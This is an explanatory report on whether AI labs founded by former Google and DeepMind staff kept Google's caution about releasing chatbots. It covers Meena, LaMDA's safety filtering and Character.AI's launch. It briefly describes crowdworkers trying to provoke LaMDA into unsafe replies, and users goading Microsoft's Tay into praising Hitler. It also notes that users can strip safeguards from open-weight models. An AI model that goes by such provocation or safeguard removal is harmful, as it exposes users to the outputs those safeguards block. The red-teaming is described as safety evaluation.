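# Whether AI labs founded by Google alumni kept Google's caution about releasing chatbots

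## What release caution means and which Google staff founded these labs

Between 2020 and 2022, Google had some of the strongest chatbots in existence but did not let the general public use them. The first was Meena, which Google researchers described in a 2020 paper, and its successor was LaMDA. From 2021 on, several former employees of Google or DeepMind, the British AI lab that Google bought in 2014, founded companies and had to decide how to release their own models. Four of these companies are Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Inflection, which built a supportive chatbot named Pi; and Mistral, a French lab that publishes models for anyone to download. The Spokesman-Review's *‘Chat’ with Musk, Trump or Xi* also lists Cohere, Adept and InWorld AI among the start-ups that former Google employees had founded by October 2022.

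It is hard to say whether these founders kept Google's caution, because "caution" covers several practices and a lab can keep one while dropping another. For example, one company might open its chatbot to everyone on the first day but bar children from using it, while another might test a model on a few hundred people for six months and then publish it in a form it can't withdraw. Which company is more cautious depends on the practice being compared. The founders' histories also make the question harder, since some left Google over its refusal to release a chatbot and others had left before that argument began.

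### Language models, chatbots and open weights

A language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to each word that might come next. A developer trains it on an enormous body of writing, correcting its wrong guesses. Noam Shazeer, one of Character.AI's founders, told Patel in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer* that the problem appeals partly because it is simple to state and the web supplies so much training text. Each correction during training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units influence one another. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

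After this first training, a model can continue text but does not yet converse well. Developers improve it by fine-tuning, a smaller round of further training on selected examples. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, cites Google's fine-tuning of LaMDA on annotated data, which made its answers more factual. Another method uses human preferences. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of short video clips and asked which showed the better behaviour. They trained a second program to predict those choices, then trained the first system to score well on its predictions. Their tests used simulated robots and Atari games, but developers now use the same idea to train language models to give replies people prefer.

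A chatbot is the product that a developer builds around a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classes GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. A developer can add safeguards to the model itself, for example by fine-tuning it, or to the system around it, for example with a separate filter that blocks harmful messages.

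Open weights are weights that a developer publishes for anyone to download, run and alter. Users get the model without the system around it, and the developer cannot take it back. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the risks of such models fundamentally hard to manage, because users can trivially disable outside safeguards such as filters and can tamper with the model itself. It also credits open weights with spreading power more widely and letting outsiders do safety research.

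### Five practices

Solaiman arranges release options along a gradient of six levels, from fully closed to fully open, which mostly describe who gets access to a system. Release caution means the practices a developer uses to limit harm from a model's release, and it also covers what people can do with the product once they have it. Five practices are enough to compare Google with the four labs.

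Withholding means keeping a finished model from everyone outside the company, such as a chatbot that only employees can use. Solaiman's examples are Google's image generator Imagen and DeepMind's language model Gopher. In that non-exhaustive survey of prominent systems from 2018 to 2022, Google and DeepMind developed closed systems most often.

Staged access means opening a model to a few chosen users first and to more people later, which gives the developer time to deal with problems. As *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) explains, if the first users reach the model on the developer's own servers, the developer can update or shut down every copy when something goes wrong, and a flaw does less damage while few people have access. In the best-known case, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model, in four sizes over nine months in 2019 while it studied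 possible harms with outside partners.

Output controls are the training, filters or moderation that stop a model from producing certain replies, such as instructions for building a bomb. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) notes that moderation can happen anywhere from the training data to the finished output. Someone has to decide what counts as harmful. The filter on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, mainly caught sexually explicit pictures and let violence and gore through, which Solaiman treats as a value judgement about both kinds of content.

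Product limits are rules on what a product may be and who may use it, such as a minimum age of 18. They are easy to confuse with output controls, since a company that bans romantic role-play will probably enforce the ban with a filter. But a company can have strict output controls and loose product limits if, for example, it filters every sexual message out of a companion chatbot, one designed for continuing personal or emotional conversation, but offers the chatbot to thirteen-year-olds.

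Monitoring means watching for harm after release and acting on it. For example, a provider might notice that one account keeps requesting scam emails and close the account. To do this, the provider needs records of use and a way to cut off access. The researcher Toby Shevlane calls this arrangement structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises it as offering a model's capabilities through an interface the developer controls, so that the developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access.

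Much of this depends on the model staying on servers that the developer controls. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot log conversations, close accounts or check ages on other people's machines. Staged release can also fail. Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the model's weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days into the hosted release. A lab that chooses open weights can still test the model with trusted partners first, train it to refuse some requests (though others may train this out) or hold back its strongest models.

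### Practice and motive

A firm may hold a chatbot back to protect users, its reputation or its revenue, and outsiders cannot tell which from these practices alone. Solaiman similarly writes that developers may withhold code and training details that would let others copy a system because of competition and intellectual property as well as the risk of misuse.

Google had both safety and business reasons for refusing to release its chatbot. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, executives told the chatbot's creators at least once that it fell short of company standards for safety and fairness. Current and former employees also described executives as wary of what public demonstrations might do to Google's reputation and search-advertising business. Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI CEO says Google nearly launched "ChatGPT" before OpenAI*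 quotes Mustafa Suleyman, who later co-founded Inflection, as recalling that about half of his colleagues were "brutal skeptics" who objected on both grounds, saying that LaMDA would never be safe, would always invent facts and would undermine search.

Suleyman wanted the product launched, and former employees may have grievances, so these accounts may be biased, but they agree that safety was one reason among several. A new company has no search business to lose and much less reputation to protect, so a quicker release does not by itself show that its founders cared less about users than Google's executives did. Practices can be compared more reliably than motives, because launch dates, age rules and published weights are on the public record, while motives have to be inferred from what people said, often years later and with something to defend.

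### The founders before their labs

Shazeer joined Google at the end of 2000, left for a few years and returned in 2012 to join Google Brain, an AI research unit, where he helped invent the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Daniel De Freitas was an engineer at YouTube when he started the side project that became the chatbot Meena. Calcalist describes both men as former Google Brain employees. De Freitas's dates are less certain because they come from ICT Mirror, a minor outlet, which gives him five years at Google and dates the chatbot project from October 2018 to October 2021. Both men pressed Google to release the chatbot, left in late 2021 and went straight to Character.AI.

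Suleyman co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and led its applied work. Inflection AI dates his move to Google proper, as vice president of AI products and AI policy, to 2019, though SiliconANGLE (2019) reported that he would start the following January. He left in 2022, according to ITPro's *Who is Mustafa Suleyman?*. There is less information about Karén Simonyan, his co-founder at Inflection. Konrad's *Inflection AI, Startup From Ex-DeepMind Leaders, Launches Pi* credits the company to former DeepMind leaders, in the plural, which is consistent with Simonyan having been one but doesn't show when he worked there.

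Arthur Mensch joined DeepMind's Paris office in 2020 to work on language models and left in 2023 to co-found Mistral, according to his speaker biography for Slush, a start-up conference. In McKinsey's *Creating a European AI unicorn*, Mensch says he stayed at DeepMind for two and a half years.

The Anthropic founders' time at Google came earlier. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists Google Brain as the employer of both Dario Amodei and Chris Olah in June 2016. Amodei was at OpenAI by June 2017, when the paper on human preferences appeared. That paper also lists Tom Brown as an author but gives no employer for him. The Org's *Tom Brown* lists his work with Google Brain's adversarial machine learning group, which designed attacks on AI systems and defences against them, and his later engineering leadership on OpenAI's GPT-3, but gives no years. According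 to Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, all seven of the company's co-founders left OpenAI in 2020.

| Founder and lab | Google unit | Years there | Employer in between | Part in the dispute over releasing chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noam Shazeer, Character.AI | Google, then Google Brain | 2000 to 2021, with a gap of a few years before 2012 | None | Yes, pressed for release |
| Daniel De Freitas, Character.AI | YouTube, then Google Brain | About 2016 to 2021 | None | Yes, started Meena and pressed for release |
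| Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection | DeepMind, then Google | 2014 to 2022 (at DeepMind from 2010) | Greylock Partners, as venture partner, a role he kept at Inflection | Yes, wanted to launch LaMDA |
| Karén Simonyan, Inflection | DeepMind | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Arthur Mensch, Mistral | DeepMind, Paris | 2020 to 2023 | None | No known part |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Google Brain | There in June 2016, gone by June 2017 | OpenAI, until 2020 | No, left before Meena began |
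| Chris Olah, Anthropic | Google Brain | There in June 2016, gone by 2020 | OpenAI, until 2020 | No known part |
| Tom Brown, Anthropic | Google Brain | Not established | OpenAI, until 2020 | No known part |

Only Shazeer, De Freitas and Suleyman are known to have seen the dispute from inside Google, and all three wanted the company to release its chatbots. If they withheld chatbots at their own companies, they were following a policy they had argued against at Google. They could still have agreed with Google about filters or age limits, which is another reason to assess each practice separately.

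Anthropic's founders worked at OpenAI before starting the company, which weakens the case for attributing their caution simply to Google. Amodei worked on safety at Google Brain, but "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) covered accidents in machine learning, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because it was never told not to, and did not discuss how to release a chatbot. At OpenAI, he led the development of GPT-2, which became the standard example of staged release. If he learned that practice from an employer, it was more likely OpenAI than Google.

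Mistral's link to Google is even weaker, because only one of its three founders, Arthur Mensch, worked there. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix came from Meta. Mensch had no known part in the argument over LaMDA, but he worked on language models at DeepMind, which had kept its Gopher model closed, so he knew the policy of withholding models first-hand.

Several of these founders have since moved again, which limits how far anyone can trace a lab's later conduct to them. Suleyman and Simonyan went to Microsoft in March 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Shazeer and De Freitas returned to Google that August to join DeepMind, according to NBC Chicago. In June 2026, Shazeer announced that he was leaving again, for OpenAI (Axios, *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, 2026).

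## How Google kept its chatbots from the public, 2018 to 2022

The written basis for the policy that Shazeer, De Freitas and Suleyman argued against was a set of seven AI Principles, which Google published in June 2018. Employees had protested against Project Maven, a US Defense Department contract for using AI to identify and track possible drone targets. The principles are best known for the promise not to build AI for weapons, which came out of that protest, but several also applied to chatbots. Google promised to proceed only where a technology's likely benefits substantially exceeded its foreseeable risks, to avoid unfair bias over characteristics such as race and gender, and to test systems for safety, in constrained environments where appropriate. It called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development".

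The principles set no measurable bar, so their effect depended heavily on who applied them. According to Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019), a "responsible innovation" team that included ethicists, lawyers and social scientists assessed projects day to day. Senior experts with authority over launches advised on particular cases, and executives handled the hardest ones. Google says it reviewed hundreds of projects in the first year. One was a speech system that could learn a new voice from little data, which might help people who had lost the ability to speak but could also be used to fake another person's voice. Google published the paper but did not release the code or models, and it took much the same approach with Meena a few months later.

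The reviewers could also approve a launch with conditions. Cloud AI Hub, a site where companies could share AI models, would carry a lot of outside material that Google couldn't fully check. Google launched it anyway, with a plan to help users identify trustworthy models and a commitment to remove problematic ones.

### Meena and the refused requests

On 28 January 2020, Google announced Meena, a chatbot built on a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained on 341 gigabytes of public social-media conversations. In *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, Adiwardana and Luong (2020) describe comparing it with other chatbots. Paid online workers held about 100 conversations with each chatbot and judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Meena averaged 79% on the two measures, while people averaged 86%.

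The test showed that Meena could hold a conversation, but neither measure covered bias or harm. Adiwardana and Luong wrote that Google was "not currently releasing an external research demo" because safety and bias were still a "key focus area". They added that Google might release the model's checkpoint, a saved copy of its weights, "in the coming months" to help other researchers, but Google did not release it.

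Google turned down a limited release of Meena as well as a general launch, according to Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on the chatbot until 2020. He told the Wall Street Journal, in an account that Fox Business republished, that the team had proposed a limited release like OpenAI's with GPT-2. He said Google's leaders rejected the proposal because the chatbot didn't meet the AI Principles on safety and fairness. Some employees were also thinking of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had withdrawn in 2016 after users goaded it into supporting Hitler.

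Shazeer had joined the project and helped turn Meena into the larger LaMDA, and he and De Freitas kept trying to get the chatbot released. They asked Google to give outside researchers access, tried to get LaMDA into Google Assistant, the company's voice helper, and later asked for a public demo. The Assistant team began experiments in which LaMDA answered users' questions, but executives would not allow a public demo.

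These requests carried very different risks. More than 500 million people used Assistant every month, whereas a few dozen researchers could have looked for faults in the model before anyone else used it. If Google had worried only about harm to users, it would have had good reason to give the researchers access first. A Google spokesman later said that the chatbot had been through many reviews and that the company had barred it from wider release "for various reasons over the years", which does not rule out other motives.

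The risks of language models became a public embarrassment for Google. Timnit Gebru, a leading AI ethics researcher there, said in late 2020 that the company had fired her after she refused to retract a paper on the dangers of programs like LaMDA and complained to colleagues about it. Google denied firing her and called the research insufficiently rigorous. Fox Business lists internal arguments over bias among the controversies that shaped Google's caution, but it does not tie any particular refusal by Google to Gebru's departure.

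In May 2021, Google promised to double the size of its AI ethics group. A week later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, presented LaMDA at the company's annual conference by playing two recorded conversations, in which the chatbot spoke as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. Researchers had prepared them only days before. The audience could not type questions, so there was little chance of an embarrassing reply. Google named Assistant, Search and its Workspace office software as products that might use the technology (9to5Google, 2023). It was now willing to advertise the chatbot but still not to let the public use it. Shazeer and De Freitas left before the end of the year.

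### How LaMDA filtered its replies

Google worked on the problems it gave as its reason for waiting. *LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022), which Shazeer co-wrote, explains a method for making the chatbot safer. The largest LaMDA model had 137 billion parameters, about fifty times as many as Meena.

The researchers first defined a safe reply. Their objectives, which they derived from the AI Principles, cover harm, unjust treatment of groups of people, and misinformation. Some are predictable, such as a ban on promoting self-harm or giving instructions for violence. Others are much stricter. LaMDA was not supposed to give medical or investment advice, say anything sexually suggestive, or take a position for or against a political party.

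Crowdworkers then talked to LaMDA with no safety filter switched on. The researchers asked them to chat naturally in some conversations, raise sensitive topics in others, and try to make the model violate the safety objectives in the rest. The 8,000 dialogues had 48,000 turns. Three other crowdworkers checked each reply against the objectives, and a reply counted as safe only if at least two of them cleared it on every objective. They judged about 13.5% of the replies unsafe, most often because of harm. That is a high rate, but many of the conversations were attempts to provoke violations.

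Next, the researchers fine-tuned LaMDA to predict the crowdworkers' labels. They gave it a conversation, a reply and the word "unsafe", and corrected its guess about the label. The same model could then write a reply and estimate how likely a person was to call it safe. They also trained it to predict three ratings of quality:

- A sensible reply fits the context and doesn't contradict what came before.
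- A specific reply belongs to this conversation. "Me too" is a poor answer to "I love Eurovision" because it would fit thousands of other remarks.
- An interesting reply is witty, surprising or insightful, or likely to make someone curious.

When a user wrote something, LaMDA generated several candidate replies. It dropped any whose predicted safety fell below a threshold and ranked the rest by this score, where P is the predicted probability of each rating:

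3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

The user saw the reply with the highest score. Sensibleness counts three times because the researchers found that this weighting worked well.

Suppose a user asks what to do about a neighbour's dog that barks all night. LaMDA writes three candidate replies, and the safety threshold is 0.80. The numbers here are invented.

| Candidate reply | P(safe) | P(sensible) | P(specific) | P(interesting) | Score |
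|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Put a sleeping pill in its food." | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 2.40 + 0.95 + 0.70 = 4.05 |
| "That sounds annoying." | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2.85 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 3.25 |
| "Write down the times and show your neighbour, who may be out and not know." | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 2.70 + 0.85 + 0.40 = 3.95 |

The reply suggesting a sleeping pill has the highest overall score, but LaMDA removes it before ranking because its safety score of 0.30 is below the threshold. The advice about writing down the times then beats the bland reply by 3.95 to 3.25. Because LaMDA applies the safety threshold first, a reply's quality can't make up for its danger.

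The example also shows two weaknesses. If the model wrongly gave the sleeping pill reply a safety probability of 0.85, that reply would pass the threshold and be chosen. If Google raised the threshold to 0.95 to catch more such mistakes, the helpful reply would fail too, and the user would get "That sounds annoying." Thoppilan and colleagues suggest that different applications might need different thresholds.

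They also used the predictions to improve the replies LaMDA wrote in the first place. They scored 2.5 million turns of dialogue from the original training data, kept the 800,000 that were predicted to be safe and of good quality, and fine-tuned the model on those.

### What the tests found and what they missed

The researchers tested LaMDA on 1,458 turns from the provocative conversations that they had held back from training. Fine-tuning raised the largest model's share of safe replies from 88% to 95.2%. Making the model bigger had helped much less. Without fine-tuning, the version with 137 billion parameters scored only about three points higher than one with 2 billion.

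Whether 95.2% is good enough depends on how many people use the product. If each of Assistant's 500 million monthly users had made one provocative remark a month, a 4.8% failure rate would have meant 24 million unsafe replies a month. The real number would probably have been far lower, because most people don't try to provoke their voice assistant. But with that many users, a result that looks good in a paper might still worry an executive.

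LaMDA also got facts wrong. Even after the researchers trained it to look up claims with a search tool, they could trace only 73.2% of its replies about the outside world to a known source.

Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledge that their safety score combines many kinds of harm into one number and treats a mildly offensive reply the same as a dangerous one. The crowdworkers were all in the United States, and people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented. Most of them could find common problems but not rare ones, which may be the worst. The score also misses harm that builds up slowly, such as a user coming to depend on the chatbot. The researchers describe their work as a recipe that could "eventually" lead to versions ready for products.

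In one of their sample conversations, safety training improved a reply by these rules but still left it poor. A user said they felt depressed and asked what to do. The model without safety training suggested a walk, a book, calling a friend and, if none of that worked, seeing a psychiatrist. The fine-tuned LaMDA suggested watching stand-up comedy, so that the user would laugh and forget about it. The paper prints the two replies side by side to illustrate the effects of safety training, and notes that some of LaMDA's replies "are still problematic".

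Thoppilan and colleagues also warned about people treating the model as human. People tend to bring social expectations to a program that behaves like a person, even when they know it isn't one, and may confide in it in return when it seems to confide in them. Others may not realise they are talking to a machine. The researchers worried that someone could use the model to deceive or manipulate people, or to imitate a particular person's way of talking. But none of their safety objectives dealt with emotional attachment, and they left the chatbot's potential to exploit users' trust for later research. De Freitas and Shazeer had their names on a warning about this risk before their own company released character-playing chatbots to the public.

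### A shelved launch and the AI Test Kitchen

Google came closer to a release in 2022. Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had worked with LaMDA and decided that it was sentient, said the company considered launching a version at its conference that May but dropped the plan when his conclusions began to cause controversy inside Google. This is only his account, and it gives him a central part in the decision, so it deserves some caution.

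Lemoine's claims became public in June. Kahn (2022) reported in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* that Google said it had investigated the claims, found them baseless, and put him on paid leave partly for leaking confidential information. Google later fired him. Experts overwhelmingly thought he was wrong about LaMDA, but he had given Google a vivid example of the risk in the paper. If an engineer who knew the system was a program could come to see it as a person, members of the public probably could too.

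In August 2022, Google began giving some outsiders staged access to LaMDA, which it had previously withheld, through an invitation-only app called AI Test Kitchen. The app did not allow open-ended conversation. Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn't Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots* describes a set of structured scenarios, and 9to5Google's *Google looking into AI chat space for 2023* counts three demos, all much narrower than ChatGPT.

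*Google's scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle* (O'Brien, 2023) reports that Google ran a similar trial with several novelists, inviting them to try a writing assistant based on LaMDA. Some found it useful for research, but it wrote clichéd prose and showed some gender bias. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research, told the Associated Press in November 2022 that Google did not want people to be able to "produce stuff en masse without any controls". He didn't think it would be responsible for Google to lead the way in that. Four weeks later, OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public.

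### Safety as the reason

Google said its chatbots weren't safe enough to release, and it said so well before ChatGPT made the company look slow. It cited safety and bias when it announced Meena in January 2020. Nemade, speaking after he had left the project, recalled that Google refused even a limited release for the same reasons. The LaMDA results show that these problems were real.

Prabhakar Raghavan, who ran Google's search business, repeated the explanation under oath in October 2023, in the US Justice Department's case against Google over its dominance in search. He testified that releasing the technology was "not quite yet responsible" because of "concerns about factuality and toxicity" (Alba and Nylen, 2023, *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*). He had an obvious reason to say this, since the government was arguing that Google had held the technology back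 to protect a monopoly. But his account matches what Google's researchers had written at the time.

Safety concerns alone do not easily explain why Google changed course so quickly. Google announced its own public chatbot, Bard, within about ten weeks of ChatGPT's release, although such models still made up facts. It told the Wall Street Journal that it wanted testers to have Bard even if the chatbot wasn't perfect. The Justice Department argued that this speed showed Google had been holding back. Elizabeth Reid, a Google vice president for search, denied in court that the company had rushed Bard out to beat Microsoft. Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* treated her denial as an attempt to rewrite history.

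However, Google could reasonably have lowered its bar for release after ChatGPT without having been insincere before. Once anyone could use ChatGPT, keeping LaMDA private protected far fewer people, because someone who wanted a chatbot to write abuse or misinformation could get one elsewhere. Google's 2018 principles list whether a technology is "unique or more generally available" among the things to consider before a release. This defence is weaker for Google's refusal to give outside researchers access, because they would have helped it find the faults it was worried about.

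### Reputation as the reason

About a week after ChatGPT became popular, Google employees asked at a staff meeting whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, its head of AI, answered that giving people wrong information carried much more "reputational risk" for Google than for a start-up, so Google was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", according to Slashdot's *Google Execs Warn Company's Reputation Could Suffer If It Moves Too Fast*, which quotes CNBC's report of the meeting. He joked that a chatbot unsure of an answer might say that elephants lay the largest eggs. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said Google had to be "bold and responsible" and promised more in 2023. As Gizmodo explains their argument, users who saw a Google chatbot produce hateful misinformation might also stop trusting Google's search results.

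This is fairly good evidence, because Dean and Pichai were talking to their own staff, and worry about the company's reputation is a less flattering motive than worry about users. But they were also defending a decision that employees had just questioned, and Dean mentioned bias, toxicity and safety too. *Google SVP says A.I. breakthroughs are accelerating* (Robison, 2022) reports that James Manyika, another senior executive, spoke of an "extraordinary range of risks and challenges" at a public conference that same month.

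Concern for reputation and concern for safety usually lead to the same decisions, since a chatbot that insults its users harms them and embarrasses its maker. They can lead to different decisions when harm is hard to see, or when something is embarrassing but not very dangerous. A company that cared only about its reputation might worry more about a screenshot of one racist joke than about thousands of lonely people slowly coming to depend on a chatbot. Several of Google's decisions fit a concern for reputation. It presented a recorded conversation with Pluto, which couldn't go wrong on stage, and outside researchers might have published any faults they found. If Lemoine is right about the shelved launch, Google also cancelled it over a controversy, when the model was no more dangerous than before.

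Concern for reputation would also explain the timing. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, written soon after ChatGPT appeared, argues that OpenAI would now take criticism that would otherwise have fallen on Google, and that people would learn from ChatGPT's mistakes not to expect too much of chatbots. Both effects would make a release less risky for Google's reputation without making its chatbot any safer.

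### Search revenue as the reason

Suleyman gave a harsher explanation in a May 2023 Washington Post article, *Google shared AI knowledge with the world until ChatGPT caught up*. He said that Google had not really been cautious at all, that its leaders "weren't willing to undermine their existing revenue streams and business models", and that only "a real external threat" had made them act.

Google had a financial motive for holding its chatbots back. Its parent company, Alphabet, took in nearly $283 billion in 2022, mostly from search advertising. Google earns much of that when people click on advertisements in search results. A chatbot gives them one answer, after which they may have no reason to click on anything. TheWrap quotes Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, calling this a real case of the innovator's dilemma, in which a successful firm hesitates to sell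 a new product that could reduce sales of its old one. Even after Google began adding chatbot-style answers to search in 2023, Fortune was still asking whether they would make money.

Suleyman knew the arguments first-hand, but he spoke in the same week that his new company launched Pi, so he had a reason to portray Google as timid and slow. He later changed his account, saying that half of his colleagues had been sceptical and that the threat to search was only one of their objections. The other half saw LaMDA as the "future of search", according to ITPro's *'LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT'*. His later account sounds more like a company that couldn't agree than one that had decided to protect its revenue.

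The explanation also fits some refusals better than others. In 2020, Meena could not look anything up, so it was unlikely to replace a search engine soon, although De Freitas and Shazeer were already telling colleagues that such chatbots would change how people searched. The threat was easier to see by 2022, but Google was then testing generated answers in search internally, which suggests that it was looking for a way to use the technology in its main business. Raghavan gave a similar account in court, saying that Google kept the technology "behind the covers" while gradually developing it.

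Inaccurate answers could also cost Google money. Dexter Thillien, an analyst at the Economist Intelligence Unit, told the Associated Press that a wrong answer is "not great for a search engine". An executive who refused to put LaMDA into search might have been protecting Google's income as well as keeping false information from users.

The Justice Department had the best opportunity to show that revenue was the real reason, because it could call Google's executives as witnesses and use internal documents. According to Alba and Nylen's account of the trial, the department's evidence was meant to show that Google had long had the people and technology to offer AI-generated search answers, and that it moved quickly once Microsoft became a threat. This supports the claim that Google could have released something sooner, but it is weaker evidence about motive, because a company protecting its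 reputation would also have had reason to move once OpenAI had gone first.

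## Character.AI leaves Google and launches, 2021 to mid-2024

According to Fox Business, Sundar Pichai personally asked Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer to stay at Google and keep working on LaMDA, but he did not promise to release it to the public. They left in late 2021 and incorporated Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, that November. In September 2022, about eleven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, they opened their chatbot service to anyone who registered.

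### Why they left

Shazeer and De Freitas told colleagues that they were frustrated at not getting their chatbot out to the public. Shazeer later said they had decided that "we'd probably have more luck launching stuff as a startup". In *Your AI Friends Have Awoken*, an April 2023 episode of the technology podcast No Priors, he guessed that Google held LaMDA back because large companies worry about "launching products that can say anything" and have to weigh the risks against the possible gains. A start-up could move faster, so he and De Freitas resolved to build something and "launch as fast as we can".

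In September 2023, Sarah Wang, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Character.AI, asked Shazeer why he had left Google (Shazeer and Wang, 2023, *Universally Accessible Intelligence*). He said there was "too much brand risk in large companies to ever launch anything fun", and that he had wanted to "maximally accelerate". De Freitas, who returned to Google in August 2024, had been blunter in March 2023, when Google was bringing out its own chatbot, Bard. *Google's deal for Character.AI is about fundraising fatigue* (Axios, 2024) reports that he wasn't worried about competing with Google because "Google will never do anything fun." NBC Chicago quotes him more fully, including his explanation of how he knew this: "Because we worked there."

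Shazeer also wanted to move quickly because a popular chatbot could help pay for the research he cared about. He believed the surest way to improve language models was to spend far more on training them, perhaps a billion dollars instead of a million. Nobody would spend that much until someone had shown the technology was valuable to huge numbers of people, and he thought a chatbot could do that. He also hoped better AI would eventually speed up medical research.

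The founders said most of this while promoting their company, and Shazeer gave both of his long interviews to investors in it. Wang sat on its board, and Elad Gil, one of the podcast's hosts, had invested his own money. Even so, their account of Google matches what Jeff Dean told Google's staff about reputational risk. Dean thought this risk justified going slowly, but Shazeer and De Freitas saw it as a good reason to leave.

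*Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* (Garcia, 2024), a lawsuit against Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of Garcia's son, alleges that the founders and Google understood that the pair would have to leave the company to get around its safety policies. Garcia offers little direct evidence of this, and Pichai's attempt to keep them counts against it. Shazeer made his remarks about fun and acceleration almost two years after he left, but the complaint places them before his departure, which would make them look like a plan.

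### How a character works

Character.AI let users create the characters they talked to. A user filled in a short form with a name, a picture, a one-line tagline, a description of up to 500 characters and a greeting. They could also add a "definition", a longer text that usually contained sample dialogue showing how the character should talk. The creator could keep the character private, share it by link or open it to everyone. Shazeer said a name and a greeting were usually enough for a famous person, because the model had already been trained on text about them.

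Character.AI's own language model, which the company had trained from scratch, played every character. Filling in the form gave this model extra text to use when predicting what came next, and did not train a new one. For example, a user might create Marta, a retired sea captain who is rude to people who have never left land. When a stranger complains to her about a bad week at work, the model receives Marta's details along with the conversation so far, and continues it as a rude sea captain plausibly would.

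*Character Book*, the company's guide for creators, lists three influences on a reply besides the creator's text. The first is the conversation. According to the guide, a character built to play a word game may follow along if the user starts talking about something else. The second is the user's "persona", a self-description they can write for characters to read. The third is feedback. Users could give replies star ratings, which slowly changed how a character responded.

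Feedback also went into the shared model. Wang (2023), in *Investing in Character.AI*, described a "data flywheel" in which the company used people's conversations to improve the model, which would attract more conversations. She praised the model for a "conversational empathy" that "captures and holds the consumer's attention". Wang was writing as an investor and did not explain whether the training rewarded long conversations directly or only replies that people liked. Either way, the signal came from users' enjoyment. Unlike the crowdworkers who judged LaMDA's replies, a user giving Marta four stars had no list of safety objectives to apply.

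Shazeer said in September 2023 that the model behind the characters could take in only a few thousand tokens, or pieces of words, so that a "lifelong friend remembers what happened for the last half hour". Some people talked to characters for hours a day anyway. Shazeer wanted to lengthen the memory, and the company meanwhile made the characters more lifelike by adding voice features. By Garcia's account, it gave them voices in November 2023, at first for paying users, and added two-way voice calls in June 2024.

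### What Google had refused to ship

The founders had asked Google for a trial with outside researchers, but no such trial is known to have preceded Character.AI's public beta, which Know Your Meme dates to 16 September 2022. Google had opened its AI Test Kitchen weeks earlier, with three narrow demos for invited users. Character.AI let anyone who registered talk about almost anything, for as long as they liked, with a character that another user might have written that day. Shazeer told the Washington Post, in a report that The Spokesman-Review reprinted, that he loved "presenting language models in a very raw form".

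Many of Character.AI's characters would have broken LaMDA's rules on misinformation, party politics and medical advice. When the Post's reporter tried the Donald Trump character, it mentioned reports of possible voter fraud and said it wanted an investigation. People were soon using the psychologist characters for support.

Shazeer said on No Priors that assistants like Google's had to be careful because a company that presents one personality to the whole world can't let it offend anyone. The result is as bland as the Queen of England. If users could invent as many personalities as they liked, each could have opinions. This probably made the product more interesting. It also reduced the risk to the company's reputation, since people would be more likely to blame a rude remark on the character than on Character.AI. But letting users invent the characters would not make bad advice any less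 harmful to someone who followed it.

### Safeguards at launch

The clearest early safeguard was a line above every chat that read, "Remember: Everything Characters say is made up!" By 7 October 2022, Character.AI displayed this line and an "AI" label beside each character's name. De Freitas compared the line to the disclaimer on a film based on real events, which tells the audience to expect some invention. Shazeer said presenting the chatbots as characters protected users from some of the risks.

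That is true of the risk of believing something false. A person who knows that Napoleon is a computer program will probably check what he says about Waterloo before using it in an essay. But the notice does much less to stop people from confiding in a character as they would in a person, a risk the founders' own LaMDA paper had warned about.

The company also tried to control what characters said. The Post's reporter asked several characters, including Satan, which race was best, and got answers about equality and diversity like those LaMDA had given. The company had removed a Hitler character made by a user, and Shazeer said it was working on stopping people from creating others like it. But he defended some alarming characters, saying a trainee therapist might want to practise on a chatbot that acted suicidal.

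Character.AI added a filter on replies "shortly after" the launch, according to *CharacterAI*, an entry in the fan-written wiki Fanlore. No more precise date is available. By April 2023, according to Shazeer, the company had filters to block pornography and to avoid encouraging people to hurt themselves or others. Nerdschalk's *Can You Get Banned From Character AI?* quotes the terms of service, which also banned "vulgar, obscene, pornographic" material.

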